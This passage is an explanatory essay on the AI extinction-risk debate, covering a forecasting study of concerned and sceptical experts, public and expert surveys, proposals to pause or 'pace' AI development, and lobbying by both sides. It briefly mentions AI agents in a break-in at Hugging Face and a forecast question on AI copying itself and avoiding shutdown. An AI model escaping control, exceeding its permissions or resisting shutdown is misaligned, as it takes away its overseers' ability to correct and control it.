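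The study can't show how opinions are distributed among experts, because it had only 22 participants and the institute selected them because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. The sceptics also weren't optimists like Andreessen. Several thought their own estimates were alarmingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

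### What would change their minds?

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions whose answers, mostly by 2030, might change people's estimates. The institute asked for forecasts on the best of them. A useful question has an answer that is uncertain and that would move someone's estimate a long way. The mathematics limits how far anyone can expect to move. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is an event that may happen by 2030, then

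$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + \bigl(1 - P(C)\bigr)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28 per cent if it did. To be consistent, she must lower it to about 15.7 per cent if it doesn't. A sceptic who starts at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that he will later raise his estimate to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent.

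The figures below are median estimates, in per cent, of the chance of catastrophe by 2100, depending on what happens by 2030. The institute calculated each median separately, so together they don't represent any one person's estimates.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25 | 23 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
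| respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 6 | 32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| major powers go to war | 40 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 28 | 17 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| technologies able to cause extinction make progress | 25 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| AI noticeably speeds up American economic growth | 25 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer to the METR question, one of the best at bringing the groups together, would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Learning about economic growth, which people often argue about, would have changed almost nobody's mind.

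Most of the questions run until 2030, but there is already some evidence. One question asked whether AI would solve new mathematical problems, and AI has since helped to solve some. Whether these meet the question's exact terms hardly matters, because neither group expected the answer to change its estimate much.

The break-in at Hugging Face is relevant to the METR question, but the agents weren't mainly trying to copy themselves or resist shutdown, so the incident doesn't clearly count as a yes. Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw that people who expect AI to be dangerous may imagine a frightening version of an event, while sceptics may imagine one that meets the definition only on a technicality. Warners can see the break-in as an escape, and sceptics can see it as a badly designed test with too few safeguards.

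The forecasters' records don't settle the disagreement either. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions from the institute's 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025, and both groups had underestimated AI's progress.

### Different starting points

The deeper disagreement in the institute's study seems to have been about which facts to reason from. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so extinction within a lifetime is very unlikely. Concerned participants reasoned from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, since people drove many large mammals to extinction. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The categories used by Koçak and colleagues would largely hide this difference.

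A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this needn't reflect a general taste for theory, because people who predict a break with history can't point to precedents and have to rely on theory. Another reader accepted this but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. Both points are fair. Testing them would mean checking whether the same people trust such arguments on other subjects, which the study didn't do.

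Some of the gap may also come from how people turn ignorance into a number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one face and three faces whose markings nobody knows. Asked how confident they are of rolling a star, one person could reasonably say one in six, because only one star is certain. Another could take the question to be whether a star could come up and reasonably say four in six, because any of the unknown faces might have one. Two people who know the same things can therefore give very different figures.

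Estimates of the risk also depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. In March 2026, 89 people completed surveys before and after a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate afterwards was 70 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The Harvard question was about extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development goes on unimpeded, and the respondents had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

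### Experts and the public

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that experts were less worried about AI than the public, which suggests that knowledge of AI doesn't generally make people worried. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts in 2024, drawing the experts from authors and speakers at AI conferences.

| Opinion | AI experts | Public |
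|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56 per cent | 17 per cent |
| more excited than concerned | 47 per cent | 11 per cent |
| more concerned than excited | 15 per cent | 51 per cent |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76 per cent | 24 per cent |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39 per cent | 64 per cent |
| government won't go far enough in regulating AI | 56 per cent | 58 per cent |

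Field's and Pew's results are compatible, because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing the literature on its dangers. Experts may also be more hopeful because they see what AI can do, or because hopeful people choose to work on it. Many members of the public have more to lose, since AI may affect them at work without their having any say in how their employers use it.

In Pew's June 2025 survey, 50 per cent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Probably few of them formed that opinion because of Omohundro's argument about chess robots, so public concern is poor evidence that safety warners have persuaded people.

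Experts are divided in ways that have little to do with technical knowledge. In Pew's survey, 63 per cent of male experts thought AI would be good for the country, compared with 36 per cent of female experts.

### Temperament, profession and loyalty

A study of arguments can miss why people find some of them convincing. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that its sceptical participants spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and wrote more emails, and suggested that they might be more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants might be more open to new experiences. But deadlines and emails are crude measures of personality, and the concerned participants may have had less time.

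Profession is more clearly linked to opinion. On Field's five-point scale, safety researchers rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 on average, while people in industry rated it 3.57. Koçak and colleagues likewise found that podcast guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic. A job can shape a person's views through colleagues, daily experience and money, but views also influence which jobs people take and leave. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, for example, a survey would have counted one fewer worried person in industry.

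Group loyalty is harder to separate from good reasoning. Sceptics would learn most from finding out whether other superforecasters had changed their minds. The sceptics' median estimate was 50 times higher if that happened than if it didn't. Respected alignment researchers would greatly influence concerned participants.

Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, though it could also be tribalism. Relying on colleagues this way is sensible for any one person, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds, the group can keep believing something for years after the evidence has turned against it.

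## What does each side want done, and who stands to gain?

Only some of the main demands that people worried about AI have made since 2023 are calls to slow down, though news reports often describe them all that way.

### Five demands in their own words

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. If the laboratories didn't do this quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. The letter has 31,810 signatures. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other research could continue and that people could keep using existing products. The letter also called for a new regulator, tracking of large computing facilities, and liability for harm caused by AI.

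In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It proposed no policy, which helps explain how the heads of competing companies could all sign it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger demand, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Unlike a six-month pause, the ban would have no fixed end date. It would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could proceed safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't specify how to measure either condition. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

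Employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), it asks the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. These tools would make it possible to slow development, but the letter does not ask anyone to do so yet. Within days it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, think the letter implies that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to slow down is a good remedy.

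In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," but added that this didn't mean halting training. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

He also said a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers far more, and he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about research, but the 2023 signatories also wanted regulators and auditors, which take years to establish however capable the models are.

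AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" more strictly, as controlling when AI above a specified level of ability gets developed. By that definition, a company that accepted evaluators and tested its models for longer, but still reached every level of ability on schedule, would satisfy part of Amodei's plan without pacing.

| Demand | What it asks for | By early December 2026 |
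|---|---|---|
| pause letter, March 2023 | six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | not met |
| extinction statement, May 2023 | a "global priority" | too vague to judge |
| superintelligence statement, October 2025 | a ban until scientists and the public are satisfied | not met |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | government help to build the means of slowing down | barely begun |
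| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | evaluators inside companies | partly met |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | coordination among democracies, then with rivals | a US–China hotline for AI incidents, but no agreed limits |

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators that autumn, and OpenAI promised to admit them too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that the companies haven't given the evaluators full employee access, because protecting trade secrets makes that expensive and annoying. The heavy redactions in METR's report on Anthropic support his complaint.

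### A speed limit for self-improvement

Amodei went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can build its own successors, and pace development more generally. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

The speed limit is a waiting period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier help build later ones, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Even if AI could design and train its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait about 26. But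 a wait limits the number of generations, not how much each one improves, and a single large improvement could be enough to cause trouble.

Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This doesn't satisfy campaigners who want international limits on building powerful AI at all. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori made that objection to Amodei's June 2026 policy proposals, which he thought did nothing about catastrophic risk.

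### What the other side wants

Andreessen set out the accelerationists' programme in his 2023 manifesto. He wanted large companies to build AI as fast as they could, start-ups to compete with them freely, governments to leave open-source AI alone, and the West to win the race with China. In practice, his allies have put much of their effort into trying to replace state AI laws with a light national rule.

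The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission suggested that existing federal rules override some state laws. None of these is a statute, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

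The two governments whose agreement Amodei most needs both objected to his proposed slowdown, for opposite reasons. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected it in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* attacked Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Trump instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of checks: controls on its models, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. The Western Journal's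 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

The accord gave the warners some of the inspection they wanted but not the slowdown, because none of its four layers limits how fast AI is developed. This is why Nvidia could sign it while its chief executive campaigned against slowing down.

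Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for example by adding to inequality.

Some opponents of a slowdown still accept limits. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee fears that worry about self-improving AI will lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI, which researchers have done for years. But he supports laws to stop companies from letting AI develop its successors without practical human control. Amodei wants much the same, so they disagree mostly about how to write the rule.

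### Unlikely allies

In July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in backing Amodei's proposal. Freedom Bunker notes that Google still released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

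The prisoner's dilemma explains how a company can want a slowdown and still not slow down. Suppose two companies each most want to race while the other waits, then for both to slow down, then for both to race, and least want to wait while the other races. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get their third choice. An enforceable rule that made both slow down would get them their second choice. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* gives the example of OpenAI, whose safety rules have since 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

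This is a reasonable excuse for a company that fears losing customers, but a weaker one for a company that believes racing could kill everyone, because winning would be worth nothing if it did.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has become a leading opponent of the slowdown and wants light regulation. Amodei's plans would hurt his business, since slower development could reduce demand for chips and Amodei also wants tighter limits on selling them to China. Huang has a powerful ally in Trump. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it.

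Texas Public Radio reports that Senator Sanders, who appeared with Bannon in September, wants an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wants a slower pace, a national regulator and a complete break with China on AI. They can oppose the same companies in Washington, but a government could hardly negotiate a treaty with China while trying to "quarantine" it.

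### Are the warnings advertising?

Critics of the AI companies suspect that every warning serves someone's interests. In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders call the debate "a contest about control and power". They describe three factions, the "doomsayers" who fear extinction, the "reformers" who fight present harms and the "warriors" who talk about national security. They openly side with the reformers, and they urge readers to ask what each faction stands to gain.

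Some critics say that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous, since anything that could end the world must be very capable. They can point to the timing of Amodei's essays. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that his June essay appeared in the same month as a draft filing for a public share sale, and in the same week as a new model. Quartz described an earlier essay as partly "a positioning statement". Plans for the share sale were still going ahead when he called for a slowdown in September.

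But Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and Hinton and Bengio give similar warnings though neither sells a chatbot. If the warnings are advertising, they seem to work badly on the public. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Investors, who matter to a company selling shares, may react differently.

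A warning is better evidence of sincerity when whoever gives it has to sacrifice something. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is plausible, but only Anthropic knows whether the model would have been ready to train in November, and it can present any delay it needed anyway as caution.

### Baptists and bootleggers

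Andreessen argues that safety rules protect large companies from small ones. He borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal drink. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely warn about AI's dangers, and the bootleggers are the heads of AI companies who would profit from rules that keep out competitors. He expects the company heads to get the rules they want.

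Regulation can protect established companies from competition. A law that costs $5 million a year to comply with would barely affect Google but could put a start-up out of business. Schneier and Nathan Sanders made the same criticism of rules that Altman and Mark Zuckerberg supported in 2023. In November 2026 Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, accused Amodei of letting established companies write the rules. Le Pogam also asked who would oversee officials with the power to shut AI down, a fair question for anyone who worries about concentrated power.

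Whether a rule shuts out small rivals depends largely on whom it covers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026, applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Suppose a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour. Then

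$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}\times3600}\approx 69\text{ million hours}$$

which comes to nearly $140 million. A start-up with that much to spend on one model can afford an auditor. The threshold will catch smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, however, unless Congress keeps raising it.

The theory also predicts that large companies will welcome regulation, but they often don't. Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe how big American companies lobbied to exempt their general-purpose AI from the strictest European rules. OpenAI's president helped found the main political fund against strict AI laws. Andreessen's charge is stronger when applied to particular rules, such as restrictions on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic didn't sign a July 2026 letter defending open-weights models, but it says it has never advocated banning them.

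### Shares and campaign money

Optimists have interests too, and larger ones. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies, Huang sells them chips, and Brockman helps run OpenAI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 election cycle and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mainly to Republicans.

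Part of this money went to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results in the November midterms:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| aim | light federal regulation | stricter regulation |
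| well-known donors | Andreessen, Brockman | Amodei |
| spending | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future wanted Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, to lose, and he did. But his defeat angered OpenAI's staff so much that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

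The two success rates, 85 per cent and 59 per cent, mean little because Leading the Future supported many candidates who were going to win anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found a few days before the election that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The anti-regulation network did back a struggling Republican senator in South Carolina, but she lost, in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

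Democrats took both houses of Congress, and many had campaigned against the technology industry, but that doesn't guarantee a strict AI law. They have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal law. Leading the Future's spokesman more or less pointed out after the election that blocking a law takes far fewer allies than passing one.

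### The warners' donors

Warners get much of their money from a small number of people, some with close links to Anthropic. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on the condition that it didn't spend the money on elections. Texas Public Radio reports that Holden Karnofsky, who founded Coefficient Giving, one of the main funders of AI safety work, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. HR NEWS, in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, says the side asking for tougher rules also has a transparency problem.

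A small group of donors can decide which dangers researchers study and which campaigns survive. A researcher who concludes that the risk is tiny may find it harder to get the next grant. But donors don't always benefit from alarm. Someone with a stake in Anthropic gains if it sells a lot of AI under rules it can accept, and loses if governments ban superintelligence. Amadori and Zvi both criticise Anthropic's proposals as too weak, though one would expect warners to support them if donors controlled the message.

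### What a motive can tell you

A person with money at stake can still be right. Drug companies profit from vaccines, and the vaccines work. Both sides of the AI debate have a lot to gain, so dismissing everyone with a stake would mean ignoring both Andreessen and Amodei, and it would not show whether AI is dangerous.

A motive does affect how much weight to give someone's word. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

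$$\frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(\text{not }D\mid W)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(W\mid\text{not }D)}$$

where *D* means that AI is dangerous and *W* that a particular person warns about it. Suppose a listener starts with a 20 per cent belief in the danger. An independent scientist would warn with probability 0.6 if it were real and 0.1 if it weren't, so her warning raises the listener's belief to 60 per cent. A chief executive who likes publicity would warn with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and his warning raises it only to 27 per cent. If he would say the same thing in either case, it stays at 20.

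So a motive can make a warning worthless, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Likewise, a motive to reassure people wouldn't make Huang's reassurances evidence of danger. A speaker's motive matters only for claims that listeners have to take on trust, such as a company's unpublished test results. Anyone can check Omohundro's argument about the chess robot without knowing who paid him.

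### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some present-harm critics also complain that predictions of extinction take attention away from the damage AI already does. This could be true even if every warner is sincere. Schneier and Nathan Sanders quote the historian David C. Brock, who calls such fears "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones.

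Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in a 2025 paper in the journal *PNAS*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they randomly assigned people to see news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and measured how worried they were about various risks. If one fear crowds out another, people who saw the catastrophic headlines should have cared less about immediate harms.

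The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. In general, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a convenient result.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. But seeing a few headlines is unlike living through years of news coverage. And while a person can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another, a foundation that gives an extra $10 million to research on superintelligence can't give the same money to research on hiring software, and a Senate committee has only so many days for hearings. To find out whether extinction risk crowds out other subjects in funding and hearings,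 researchers would need to follow grants and legislative calendars over several years, because a survey of the public can't show this.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was largely about discrimination by automated systems, the sort of harm that Gebru and her allies want governments to tackle. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law, after Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued. The pressure came from industry and the administration, not from people worried about extinction. Six months later Public First, the fund that safety warners support, helped elect the original law's main author, Manny Rutinel, to Congress.
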